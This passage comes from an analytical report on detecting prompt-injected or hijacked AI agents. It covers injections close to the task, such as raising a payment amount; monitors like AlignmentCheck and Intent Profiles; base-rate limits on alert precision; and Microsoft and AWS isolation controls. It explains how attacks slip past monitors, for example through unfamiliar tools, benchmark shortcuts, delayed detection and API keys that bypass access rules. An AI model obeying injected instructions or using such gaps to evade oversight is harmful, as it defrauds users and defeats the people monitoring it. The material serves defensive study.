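Injections also succeed more often when they stay close to the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on AgentDojo. Standard injections, which ask for something unrelated to the task, succeeded in at most 2.2% of single attempts. Injections that stayed close to the task but made the result wrong succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4% of attempts. In a related set of harmful injections, one kept a recurring bank payment and its recipient but raised the amount from 50 to 51.

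Attacks of this kind are hard for both of Shavit's detectors to catch. The altered payment uses the tool specified in the plan, so the plan can catch the change only if the user's request gave the amount, and 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans had unrestricted arguments. The payment would also match the fingerprint, because it is a normal payment made at a normal time. The plan's 76.2% recall on hijacks therefore applies to attacks that try to make the agent do something conspicuously different, which newer models mostly refuse.

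The fingerprint results have a different weakness, because the 12 principals are random mixtures of tasks. Real people have regular correspondents, favourite files and working hours, which might make them easier to tell apart. They also change projects and cover for colleagues, which would cause more false alarms. Shavit looked at logs from real use, but they came from a single service with shared network addresses and varied too little for the test.

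Shavit's employer, Silverfort, has an interest in the subject. Silverfort (2026) announced in April that it was buying Fabrix Security to add access control for people, machines and agents as they work. Its *AI agent intent explained* presents a mismatch between an agent's declared purpose and its access as a security risk in its own right. Yet the main finding about identity in Shavit's paper is that the plan's verdicts do not help to detect a takeover. Silverfort sells identity protection and had little reason to want that result, which makes the finding easier to believe.

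### Microsoft's Intent Profile

Shavit suggests that takeovers could be detected by basing the plan on a principal's standing role. A thief's requests would then conflict with the plan even if the agent carried them out faithfully. Shavit did not test this idea. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar, an Intent Profile that sets out what an agent is for and stays the same from one request to the next.

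A language model builds the profile from three sources that the company trusts: its general policies, the description of the job the agent fills, and the agent's own configuration. If they conflict, company policy overrides the job description, and the job description overrides the configuration. The profile has five parts. For the payables agent, they might read as follows:

| Part of the profile | Possible entry for the payables agent |
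|---|---|
| Purpose | prepare correct payments to the company's suppliers |
| Tasks | read invoices, look up suppliers, prepare payments |
| Tools | payments only under €5,000 and only after a lookup |
| Data | the invoice mailbox and supplier records, for no other use |
| Boundaries | never export the supplier list; refer new bank details to a clerk |

The company has to rebuild the profile only when its policies or the agent's configuration change. A second language model uses the profile to judge requests before the agent acts, or whole runs after they finish.

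Copty and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well monitors judge complete runs on AgentDojo. They collected 10,536 runs by a GPT-4o agent under 11 kinds of attack, and the attack succeeded in 2,480 of them. GPT-4o also served as the monitor and scored each run. All the monitors in the table received the user's request and a full record of the run. Precision and recall use a fixed score threshold of 0.5.

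| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run only | 84.3% | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| With the agent's raw configuration | 89.7% | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| With the Intent Profile | 94.9% | 75.9% | 93.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, which judges actions against the request | 90.9% | 95.9% | 91.2% |

The profile-based monitor ranked runs best, but at the fixed threshold it raised far more false alarms than AlignmentCheck. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the runs without a successful attack, compared with about 1% for AlignmentCheck. A higher threshold would reduce its false alarms but also lower its recall.

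Most of those false alarms probably came from runs in which an attack failed, because only 97 runs contained no attack. A security team might welcome alerts about failed attacks. But the 97 attack-free runs are too few to estimate how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing the agent's purpose. The profiles in this test included rules on how far to trust tool outputs and where arguments may come from, which would help against prompt injection whatever the agent was for. A comparison with a monitor that received only these rules would have shown how much knowing the purpose added.

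### Whether a standing profile would reveal a takeover

AgentDojo cannot be used to answer this question because it assumes every user is genuine. A separate experiment by Copty and colleagues comes closer. They generated 887 requests to 35 invented agents and had a language model sort them into four groups: legitimate, outside the agent's purpose but innocent, deliberate misuse of the agent for another purpose, and outright attack. The model's average F1 across the groups was 79% when it was given the profile and 45% when it was given the same policies and configuration in their original form. The difference was greatest for innocent requests outside the agent's purpose, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%, mainly because, without the profile, the model had classed such requests as legitimate.

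A thief who asks an agent for something outside its job could therefore stand out, even though a plan based on the thief's own request would permit it. If someone used a clerk's account to ask the payables agent for the whole supplier list, the monitor could flag the request because it doesn't fit the profile. A language model wrote the experiment's requests to fit the four groups, and real requests are likely to be less clear-cut.

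However, the profile describes the agent, not the person using it. A thief who asks the payables agent to prepare a €4,800 payment is asking it to do its normal job. The problem is worse for a general office assistant. Every task in Shavit's takeover sessions was an ordinary workspace task, so a profile of the workspace agent would presumably have allowed them all, and its recall would have been no better than the plan's 5%.

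To detect those takeovers, the company would need a profile for each person or each job. A recruiter's profile might cover job applications and interviews but not supplier contracts, so a sudden run of requests about contracts would conflict with it. Unlike a fingerprint, such a profile could be ready on a new employee's first day. But it would also flag the recruiter's requests when she helped a colleague in purchasing, and it would miss a thief who asked only for job applications. The content of the requests would not reveal that thief, so the company would have to rely on where the session came from or on fresh proof of identity.

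Shavit's sessions could be a first test of this idea if each of the 12 principals had a written role and the tasks came from distinct jobs. Currently, all 12 share one pool of office tasks, so a person who mostly reads email can also legitimately open the calendar.

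## The Salamanca and Oslo test: rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

Most detectors for agents have scored well in tests where attacks were common and the tools were familiar. A company's own records would normally contain few attacks, and its agents gain new tools over time. Abbasi and colleagues, from Salamanca and Oslo, measured the effect of both differences. They found that a detector with a good AUROC would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, and that new tools could make it flag most harmless sessions.

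### Eleven evaluations with plenty of attacks

The team first audited eleven published evaluations of detectors that read agents' records, including those of TraceAegis, TrajAD and Praetor. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The researchers found the eleven through targeted searches, so they may have missed others.

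A test needs plenty of attacks to measure recall accurately, so a high share of attacks is not a mistake in itself. The share doesn't affect recall or the false-positive rate, but it does affect precision, which is how often a security team finds a real attack when it opens an alert.

### From recall to precision

Suppose attackers hijack a share π of N sessions. A detector with recall r flags πrN of the hijacked sessions. With a false-positive rate f, it also flags (1 − π)fN of the harmless ones. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels out:

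precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Abbasi and colleagues applied this formula to detectors they had trained on 8,775 synthetic runs from AgentDrift. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, then measured recall and false positives on 1,656 other runs, about half of them attacks. One detector, a logistic regression, used how often the agent called each tool, plus ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' responses. It had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192.

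In 1,000 sessions with a 2% attack rate, 20 are hijacked and 980 are harmless. The detector flags 0.771 × 20, or about 15, of the hijacked sessions and 0.192 × 980, or about 188, of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are hijacked, is therefore about 7.6%. On the test set, where half the runs were attacks, the same detector had a precision of about 80%.

| What the detector uses | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
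|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |

The AUROC of 0.879 doesn't reflect this, because it is based on comparing one hijacked session with one harmless session at a time. The harmless session scores higher in about 12% of those comparisons, so with 980 harmless sessions, an average of about 119 will score higher than a hijacked one.

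For half the alerts to be true, there must be as many false alerts as true ones, so (1 − π)f = πr. The false-positive rate f would then have to be 0.02 × 0.771 / 0.98, or about 1.6%, which is a twelfth of the measured rate. Raising the alert threshold to reach 1.6% would also lower recall, so the false-positive rate would have to be lower still.

Even a 2% attack rate may be unrealistically high. If the payables agent handles each of its 20 daily invoices in a separate session, a 2% rate means two successful hijacks a week. At 0.1%, or one hijack every ten weeks, the detector's precision would be 0.4%, so a clerk would read about 250 alerts to find one attack. Abbasi and colleagues chose rates from 1% to 10% for most of their tests partly because of the size of their data, and they had no field measurements of how often hijacks succeed.

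The argument long predates AI agents. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explained it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, then 100 people in a million are sick, and 99 of them test positive. So do 9,999 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of having the disease. Axelsson then considered a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true.

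Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a system that was usually wrong, but had to rely on research from power stations and factories. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic later surveyed 20 security practitioners for *99% False Positives*, and respondents confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms that needed manual checks. The evidence on the consequences is mixed, since *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study which argued that false positives did not significantly affect how security teams operate.

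### Which harmless sessions the detector sees

Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. In one of the attacks that Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated for AgentDrift, a customer asks a banking agent about a loan. The response to a routine fee lookup contains a fake policy that requires a security check at an outside address, and the agent adds that address as a payment beneficiary. In a harmless run written to look suspicious, a user asks for a summary of an email thread that includes a request to forward a document to an audit address. The agent's summary mentions a $5,000 transfer to a vendor. But the audit address belongs to the user's own company, and the agent sends the summary only to the colleagues the user named.

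The detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of these look-alikes. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all look-alikes. The 7.6% figure is based on the test set's mix of harmless sessions, 27% of which were look-alikes. A payables agent handles genuine payment requests all day, so its normal work may be closer to the look-alikes than to the ordinary runs.

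### Tool coverage and the cost of a new tool

A detector trained on an agent's past behaviour also depends on the tools the agent had at the time. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of calls in new sessions that go to tools that appeared in the detector's harmless training sessions. If the payables agent makes 60 calls a day and 15 go to a new service that checks tax numbers, tool coverage is 75%.

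To isolate the effect of coverage, the researchers hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test runs and left everything else unchanged. As coverage fell from 1 to 0, the false-positive rate rose from 0.192 to 0.657 for the detector that used tool counts, and from 0.045 to 0.737 for the detector that used tool order. At a 2% attack rate, the second detector's false alerts would rise from 44 to 722 per 1,000 sessions.

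The order-based detector also became worse at ranking sessions, with its AUROC falling from 0.936 to 0.674. The detector that used only behaviour stayed at 0.830 because it did not use tool names. With coverage at about 48%, tool counts no longer gave any advantage over behaviour alone. A company that chose the best detector in a test with familiar tools could therefore end up with the worst one after replacing its software.

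The cause is how the detectors represent an unknown tool. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight and sums the results to get the log-odds of an attack. In a session that uses only new tools, the count for every known tool is zero, which never happened in training. The researchers tested this by removing one of AgentDrift's five domains, along with all its tools, from the training data. The zeros added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the log-odds of every session in that domain, harmless or not, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. For example, a session would score about 60% instead of 20%.

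The order-based detector is a small neural network that represents all unknown tools with one shared set of numbers. No training session contained an unknown tool, so training never gave those numbers a meaning. They still pushed the scores of harmless sessions strongly towards the attack side.

New tasks done with familiar tools affected detection much less than unfamiliar tools did. The researchers found no clear change in AUROC when the test runs involved tasks absent from the training data. By this measure, the payables company should worry less about giving the agent a new kind of invoice than about connecting it to a new payment system.

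### Partial remedies

One remedy is to hide some tool names during training, a technique called dropout, so that the detector learns to handle unknown tools. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the unknown marker 20% of the time. The order-based detector then kept its false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0% as coverage fell to zero. Its AUROC still dropped from 0.943 to 0.794, but dropout did not reduce performance when all the tools were familiar. Dropout is easy to add, and any company that trains such a detector should probably use it.

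Dropout does not fix threshold problems in general. The researchers also built a detector that uses a pre-trained language model to convert the text of each step into numbers, so that it can still usefully represent an unfamiliar tool name. It ranked sessions well in domains it had not seen, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.959. But the same threshold was too low for web tasks, where the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%, and too high for banking tasks, where recall fell to 34.5%.

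A company could also reset the threshold without knowing which sessions are attacks. The researchers took 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain and chose a threshold that would flag the same share of sessions as before. This cut the false-positive rate of the detector with tool counts from more than 50% in every new domain to between 22% and 31%. But at a 2% attack rate, the recall of the order-based detector fell to between 12% and 27%. Resetting the threshold controls how many alerts the team receives, but it doesn't make the detector better at ranking attacks above normal sessions.

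### Detectors that learned the benchmark

Detectors had even more trouble with a different benchmark. The researchers trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark Shavit also used. All of them had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The detector that used tool counts flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift, but unfamiliar tools can't fully explain the failure, because detectors that read the full text of each step also failed. The same types of detector could tell the AgentDojo runs apart when the researchers trained them on AgentDojo itself, with AUROCs from 0.741 to 0.996 on different user tasks there.

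A detector based on word frequencies shows what may have gone wrong. It seemed to have solved AgentDrift, with an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alerts on 825 harmless test runs. Its strongest sign of a harmless run was the word "2026", which appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training runs and 5% of the hijacked ones. That difference comes from how a language model wrote the different kinds of run, not from how hijacked agents behave. AgentDojo has a similar shortcut. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, so a plain text search gets an AUROC of 0.998.

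High scores on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere. Attackers can also influence some of the cues that trained detectors use, so the detectors may do worse against someone who knows how they work.

### AlignmentCheck

One monitor, AlignmentCheck, kept its ranking ability on both benchmarks. Microsoft compared it with its own Intent Profile. AlignmentCheck is part of the open-source guardrail system that Meta introduced in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). It uses a language model to compare the user's request with the agent's actions and judge whether the newest step serves some other goal. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a user asks an agent to plan a beach holiday, and a travel site contains hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to an attacker. AlignmentCheck is meant to stop the agent when it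 begins summarising the chat, before it sends anything.

Abbasi and colleagues ran Meta's published prompt on finished sessions with two language models. Neither run involved any training on the benchmarks. On AgentDojo the AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. AlignmentCheck flags a session if the model objects to any step in it, which gave these results:

| Language model | Benchmark | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
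|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The choice of model made a large difference on AgentDojo, though the 32.0% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%. Some of Claude's alerts there were refusals to answer, which the software counts as objections. Microsoft's earlier test of AlignmentCheck with GPT-4o implies a precision of roughly 60% at a 2% attack rate. The results are not directly comparable, because nearly all the runs without a successful attack in Microsoft's test contained a failed attack.

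AlignmentCheck may handle new tools better because a language model can often guess from a tool's name what it does. When the researchers hid every tool name in AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck's AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A company that relies on such a monitor should give its tools descriptive names. Meta had already evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo, so its good ranking there may somewhat overstate its performance.

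### When mostly false alerts are worth reading

Low precision can still be acceptable if a missed attack costs much more than a review. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. If p is the chance that a session will cause harm, L the loss that a review would avoid and c the cost of the review, then reviewing the session pays when

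p × L > c, or p > c / L

Suppose a clerk's review costs €4 and a hijack would cost the payables company €2,000. A review is then worth its cost when the chance of a hijack is above 4 / 2,000, or 0.2%. The alerts' precision of 7.6% is far above that threshold. Reviewing all 203 alerts would cost €812 and avoid about €30,800 in losses on average.

With these costs, however, the company should not stop at the alerts. The 797 sessions without one still contain about 4.6 hijacks, a risk of 0.58% per session. It would pay to review those sessions too, and the detector would then save the company nothing. The answer changes as attacks become rarer:

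| Attack rate | Risk in a flagged session | Risk in an unflagged session | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.6% | 0.58% | every session |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.14% | alerts only |
| 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.006% | nothing |

For this detector, reviewing only the alerts is the best policy when the attack rate is between about 0.05% and 0.7%. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found nearly the same upper limit for a network detector when a missed intrusion cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. Above an intrusion rate of about 0.7%, treating every session as an intrusion had the lowest cost. They also reject AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, as a measure of a detector's value because it ignores costs and the attack rate.

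The loss should reflect the particular action. If a fraudulent payment would be lost in full, the limit is 8% for a payment of €50 and about 0.08% for one of €4,800. The loss should also reflect how reliably the reviewer recognises hijacks. A clerk who recognises only half of them avoids an average loss of €1,000 instead of €2,000, which doubles the limit to 0.4%.

The cost may also include more than the clerk's time. Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, add a penalty for disrupting legitimate activity. For the payables agent, this could be a late fee on an invoice held by mistake. They also recommend logging an attack without responding to it if the response would cost more than the damage. In their illustrative scores, a simple network scan scores 2 for damage and 5 for response, while an intruder gaining full control of a machine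 from outside scores 100 for damage and 60 for response.

### When reviewers run out of time

The cost rule assumes that the company can always buy another review for €4. If each review takes five minutes, checking 1,000 sessions takes 83 hours and checking 203 alerts takes 17. Suppose the payables clerk has only five hours, enough for 60 reviews. The order-based detector raises 58 alerts, about 14 of them true, so the clerk can check them all. If the clerk instead checks a random 60 of the 203 alerts from the detector with tool counts, only four or five will be true. Checking the highest-scoring alerts first should find more true ones.

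If the clerk had unlimited time and reviewed only alerts, the detector with tool counts would be the better choice. It finds almost two more hijacks per 1,000 sessions than the order-based detector, worth about €3,600, and the 145 extra reviews cost €580. The better detector therefore depends on how many reviews the company can do and what each one costs.

When time is short, the clerk should start with the largest expected losses, so a 2% chance of losing €4,800 (€96) comes before a 30% chance of losing €50 (€15). *A new perspective on classification* (2022) points out that methods for training cost-sensitive classifiers had not taken limited capacity into account. Lee and colleagues warn that an overloaded team may raise its thresholds and ignore real attacks, and they also recommend concentrating on the most damaging attacks.

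Requiring two detectors to agree would also shorten the queue of alerts. If the order-based detector and AlignmentCheck with Llama made independent errors on AgentDrift, only about 1% of harmless sessions and 58% of hijacked ones would be flagged by both. At a 2% attack rate, slightly more than half of these joint alerts would be for hijacked sessions. Nobody has tested this combination, and the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a harmless session that looks suspicious may well mislead both detectors.

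### Finished sessions and synthetic runs

Abbasi and colleagues scored each session only after it had ended. An alert then can't stop a payment that has already left the bank, so the company could save little of the €2,000 in the cost rule. But the payables agent only prepares payments. If the company releases them the next morning, an overnight check could still prevent the loss. The study did not test whether the same detectors could classify a session halfway through, from fewer calls.

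AgentDrift's runs are synthetic and come from a single language model. Its five domains also share no tools, so removing a domain is a more extreme change than most companies would make. Tool counts became a handicap on AgentDrift, but not consistently so when the researchers held out one AgentDojo environment at a time. The AgentDojo results are also limited, since they include only 392 harmless runs.

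Most of the detectors in the study were simple ones that the researchers built themselves, and one was their own version of a published design, so the 7.6% is not a score for TraceAegis or any other product. The formula for precision applies to every detector, but each has its own recall and false-positive rate, which may vary between companies.

A company can estimate a detector's false-positive rate on its own agent by running the detector silently for a month. If hijacks are rare, almost every alert will be false, so 30 alerts in the payables agent's 440 monthly sessions would suggest a rate of about 7%. Measuring recall takes more work, because the company has to plant attacks in a test copy of the agent and count how many the detector flags. It would need to repeat both measurements after adding a tool.

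## Microsoft and Amazon: agent risk alerts and automatic isolation

A company can get its monitoring from a cloud provider instead of training its own detector. Microsoft sells a service that flags anomalous agents and can block their access. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes instructions for using its cloud products to build baselines and isolate agents automatically. Neither company reports in its guidance how many attacks these controls catch or how many harmless agents they stop.

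### What Microsoft Entra compares

Entra is Microsoft's system for checking identities and issuing access tokens. Its ID Protection service builds a baseline of normal activity for each agent that has an Entra agent identity. Microsoft lists six detections that can mark an agent as risky:

| Detection | What it compares | Possible trigger for the payables agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | the resources the agent requests with those it usually uses | it opens the personnel files |
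| Sign-in spike | its number of sign-ins with its usual frequency | 400 sign-ins on a day that normally has 20 |
| Failed access attempt | the access it attempts with its permissions | a thief tries its token on the payroll system |
| Sign-in by risky user | the user it signs in for with the users Entra considers risky | a clerk's stolen account gives it a task |
| Threat intelligence | its activity with attack patterns known to Microsoft | it behaves like agents in an earlier attack |
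| Confirmed compromised | nothing, because an administrator makes the decision | the security team finds its stolen token |

Only the first two compare the agent with its own past. The others rely on permissions, the user's record, Microsoft's intelligence or a person's judgement, so in principle they could work on an agent's first day.

All six detections run "offline", meaning that Entra calculates them after a sign-in, so an alert can't stop the sign-in that triggered it. Microsoft's list does not specify how long the detections take. In the Drift break-in, the thieves started their bulk export from Cloudflare's Salesforce system 33 seconds after logging in.

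The detections also cover too little of an agent's behaviour to catch payment fraud. If hidden text in an invoice makes the payables agent send €4,800 to a thief, the agent still signs in normally and uses its usual payment system. The list has no detection for a new payee, an odd amount or a skipped supplier lookup. Nor does it have one for a sign-in from a new network address, which was the earliest warning sign in the Drift case. The threat-intelligence detection might flag such an address if attackers had used it before.

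### From a risk level to a block

Microsoft tells administrators that each detection contributes to an agent's risk level, which can be low, medium or high. The description of the detections doesn't include their weights, so a company can't tell from it whether one sign-in spike is enough for a high rating.

Administrators can also set the risk level themselves. Confirming that an agent is compromised raises the level to high. Confirming that the agent is safe removes the risk and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. Dismissing the risk clears the alert but lets the system flag similar activity again.

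If the payables agent has permanently started using a new tax service, "safe" is the right choice. If the alert came from a one-off clean-up of old invoices, dismissing it is better, because the same activity next month might be an attack. A mistaken "safe" could cause the system to miss an intruder, as can happen when a baseline's training data includes an attack.

Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent by default, so an agent with a high risk rating can keep working unless the company has a rule that acts on the rating. Companies set these rules in Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides whether to issue a token. Microsoft provides a template that blocks agents with a high rating. According to Microsoft, using agent risk in a rule requires a Microsoft Agent 365 licence together with either Entra ID P2 or Microsoft 365 E5.

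Entra applies the rule only when it issues or refreshes a token, so a token the agent already holds may work until it expires. Some services, however, can enforce certain changes in near real time. Microsoft adds that Conditional Access doesn't apply when an agent uses an API key, because the agent then never asks Entra for a token. If the payables agent reaches the bank with such a key, blocking the agent in Entra won't cut that connection.

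An administrator can also disable an agent by hand, which blocks all its sign-ins to Entra and connected applications. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to disable either one agent or one blueprint, the template a company uses to create a group of similar agents. Disabling a blueprint everywhere can break agents in other organisations that depend on it, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

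The same log lists a preview policy that notifies the owners of unused agents after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agents after 90 days and deletes them after 455. A policy with these limits would have acted too late to protect Zscaler, which stopped using Drift in July 2025 and lost data through Drift's token in August.

### Whether a flagged agent can prove itself

An agent that signs in with its own identity gets no chance to offer further proof. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* gives blocking as the only available control, on the grounds that an agent can't take part in an interactive check. The options are wider when a user account is involved:

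| How the agent gets access | Whose account the rules cover | What the rules can do |
|---|---|---|
| With its own identity | the agent's | block it |
| On behalf of a signed-in user | the user's | require more proof from the user, such as multifactor authentication |
| Through a user account created for the agent | that account | block it or require a device that meets company standards |

A company can require multifactor authentication (a second kind of proof, such as a code from a phone) before a user authorises an agent to read their email. This can help against a thief who has only the user's password, but not against a malicious email that the agent reads after the real user has signed in.

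The device requirement suits agents that work like employees, with their own mailboxes and a company-managed computer. A thief who copied such an agent's credentials to another machine should fail the requirement. An agent that runs in the cloud has no device to check, so the requirement would always block it. Microsoft therefore offers a condition that limits the rule to agents running on devices.

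A rule that blocks high-risk agent identities doesn't cover requests an agent makes on behalf of a user, which Microsoft describes as the most common way for agents to get access. The payables agent could be blocked from running its own overnight job and still get a token when a clerk signs in and asks it to do something. To stop both, a company has to disable the agent or add a rule for its users.

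### The gradual responses announced in October

Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, introduced controls that would let Microsoft's customers do more than block agents. Each agent would have a risk score that changes as it works. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, says the score combines signals from Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools. It rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended.

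As the score rises, the agent is first restricted to read-only access. The company can then limit which data and networks the agent can reach, end its temporary access early, or hold important actions until a verified person approves them. At the highest scores, the system isolates or stops the agent.

Making the payables agent read-only is a sensible first response, since it could still look up suppliers but not prepare a fraudulent payment. Shavit's replay of AgentDojo attacks supports this, because exempting local reads from the audit did not increase the number of attacks that reached a damaging step. But a read-only restriction would not have stopped the Drift thieves, who only needed to read. The best first restriction therefore depends on whether the main danger is an unwanted change or a leak.

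Two other planned features would reduce how much depends on the score. Agents would receive access for only one task, lose it when the task ends, and never have more authority than the person they work for. The monitoring would run outside the agent's container, so a compromised agent couldn't switch it off. Other AI agents would investigate changes in risk and could contain agents on their own. Riley reports no tests of how often these investigating agents are right.

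In late October, Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) noted that Microsoft's posts gave no release date, and cited a GeekWire report that the risk controls were in private preview. Microsoft planned to make them more widely available at its Ignite conference in November. The controls require either Microsoft 365 E7, which costs $99 per user per month, or Agent 365 with another security product. At Ignite, Microsoft (2026) announced previews of temporary privileged access and rule templates for agents.

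### How AWS advises building a baseline

AWS leaves more of the work to the customer. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends observing each agent for two to four weeks. The measurements include how often the agent chooses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes, how many tasks it completes and how often it passes a case to a person. AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, then calculates a normal range for each measurement and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside it.

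The right measurements depend on the agent's job. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests counting a support agent's outgoing emails and its searches across several customers' records, and a coding agent's code changes and commands. For the payables agent, the equivalents might be payments per day, new payees and changes to supplier records. Choosing its own measurements lets a company cover the fraud that Entra's detections would miss, but only if somebody thinks of the right one.

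Among other AWS services, GuardDuty checks for unusual combinations of cloud services, unexpected regions and known malicious addresses, and Macie checks for sensitive data in stored files and unusual access to it. AWS also suggests scoring the quality of an agent's work, because quality might drop suddenly before the agent's number of calls changes.

AWS recommends using a rolling baseline after the first few weeks, which drops old data as new data arrives. It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

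A weekly window is very short for an agent whose activity the company measures once a day. With only five weekdays of data, the payables agent's estimated standard deviation could easily be anywhere from about 1 to 5 payments, which would put its alarm limit between 23 and 35 instead of at 29. Hourly counts would provide more data, but the company would also need to allow for busy and quiet hours.

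Short windows also discard older data quickly. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft 11 days after the thieves' first login. By then, a seven-day window would have contained no data from before the break-in. AWS presents self-adjusting baselines as a way to catch gradual changes in behaviour, but they can also come to treat those changes as normal. It would help to keep the original baseline as a second reference and have a person check the difference each month.

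### Sorting the alarms

AWS sends performance anomalies to an automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to a person, and security anomalies straight to an emergency response. The aim is to keep serious alarms from getting lost among minor ones.

The guidance also distinguishes three kinds of drift, because each needs a different fix. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as suppliers sending invoices in a new format. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between input and correct output, such as when a new tax rule means the same invoice needs different treatment. Performance drift is a decline in the quality of the agent's output, such as when it misreads account numbers more often. Comparing the date of the anomaly with the dates of recent changes to the model or its settings can help identify the cause.

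An anomaly that could belong in two queues, such as a first payment to a new payee, is harder to sort. The payables company could send such cases to a clerk and hold each payment until the clerk answers.

### Evidence first, then credentials

When an anomaly passes a severity threshold, AWS recommends isolating the agent automatically, within minutes of detection. The steps run in a fixed order:

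1. The system copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage.
2. It attaches a rule to the agent's AWS role that denies every request. The role itself remains so that investigators can examine it.
3. It notifies other workflows that the agent is unavailable.

If the company stops the program without withdrawing its credentials, somebody could restart it with the same permissions. Copying the evidence first protects data that might disappear when the agent stops. But the agent can keep acting during the copying, so a slow copy could cost money. For an agent that makes payments, the company could suspend the payment tool at once and then follow the three steps.

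The rule in the second step covers only AWS services. Tokens from other providers, such as the Salesforce tokens in the Drift case, could remain valid. The company would need to revoke each one separately, so it needs a list of them before an incident.

The third step deals with unfinished work. A workflow that depends on the agent should have a circuit breaker that detects when the agent is unavailable and switches to a safe alternative. At the payables company, new invoices could go to a clerk's queue. The clerk would also see from the saved list of pending operations which payments the agent had already started, which reduces the risk of paying twice.

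AWS recommends that more than one person authorise an agent's return to service, so that no single person under pressure to clear a backlog can restore it too soon. Microsoft has a weaker safeguard. An agent's sponsor, the person responsible for it within the company, can disable it, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it.

Automatic isolation disrupts work when false alarms trigger it. Suppose the company checks ten measurements every hour for eight hours, which gives 80 readings a day. If the values follow a bell curve, 0.27% of harmless readings fall more than three standard deviations from the average. That produces about one false alarm per working week, and each would stop the agent until two people had reviewed the case. It would be safer to isolate the agent only when several signals agree, or when a single signal has few innocent explanations, such as a connection from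 a known malicious address.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | Microsoft Entra's documented controls | The AWS guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines normal | Microsoft's system, from the agent's past sign-ins and resources | the customer, who chooses the measurements and thresholds |
| Speed | detection after the sign-in, then a block at the next token request | isolation within minutes of detection, if the customer builds it |
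| Response | block or disable; further proof only where a user account is involved | any response the customer programs, including full isolation |
| Unfinished work | the block includes no fallback | circuit breakers send it elsewhere |
| Return to service | an administrator changes the risk level or enables the agent | more than one person authorises it |

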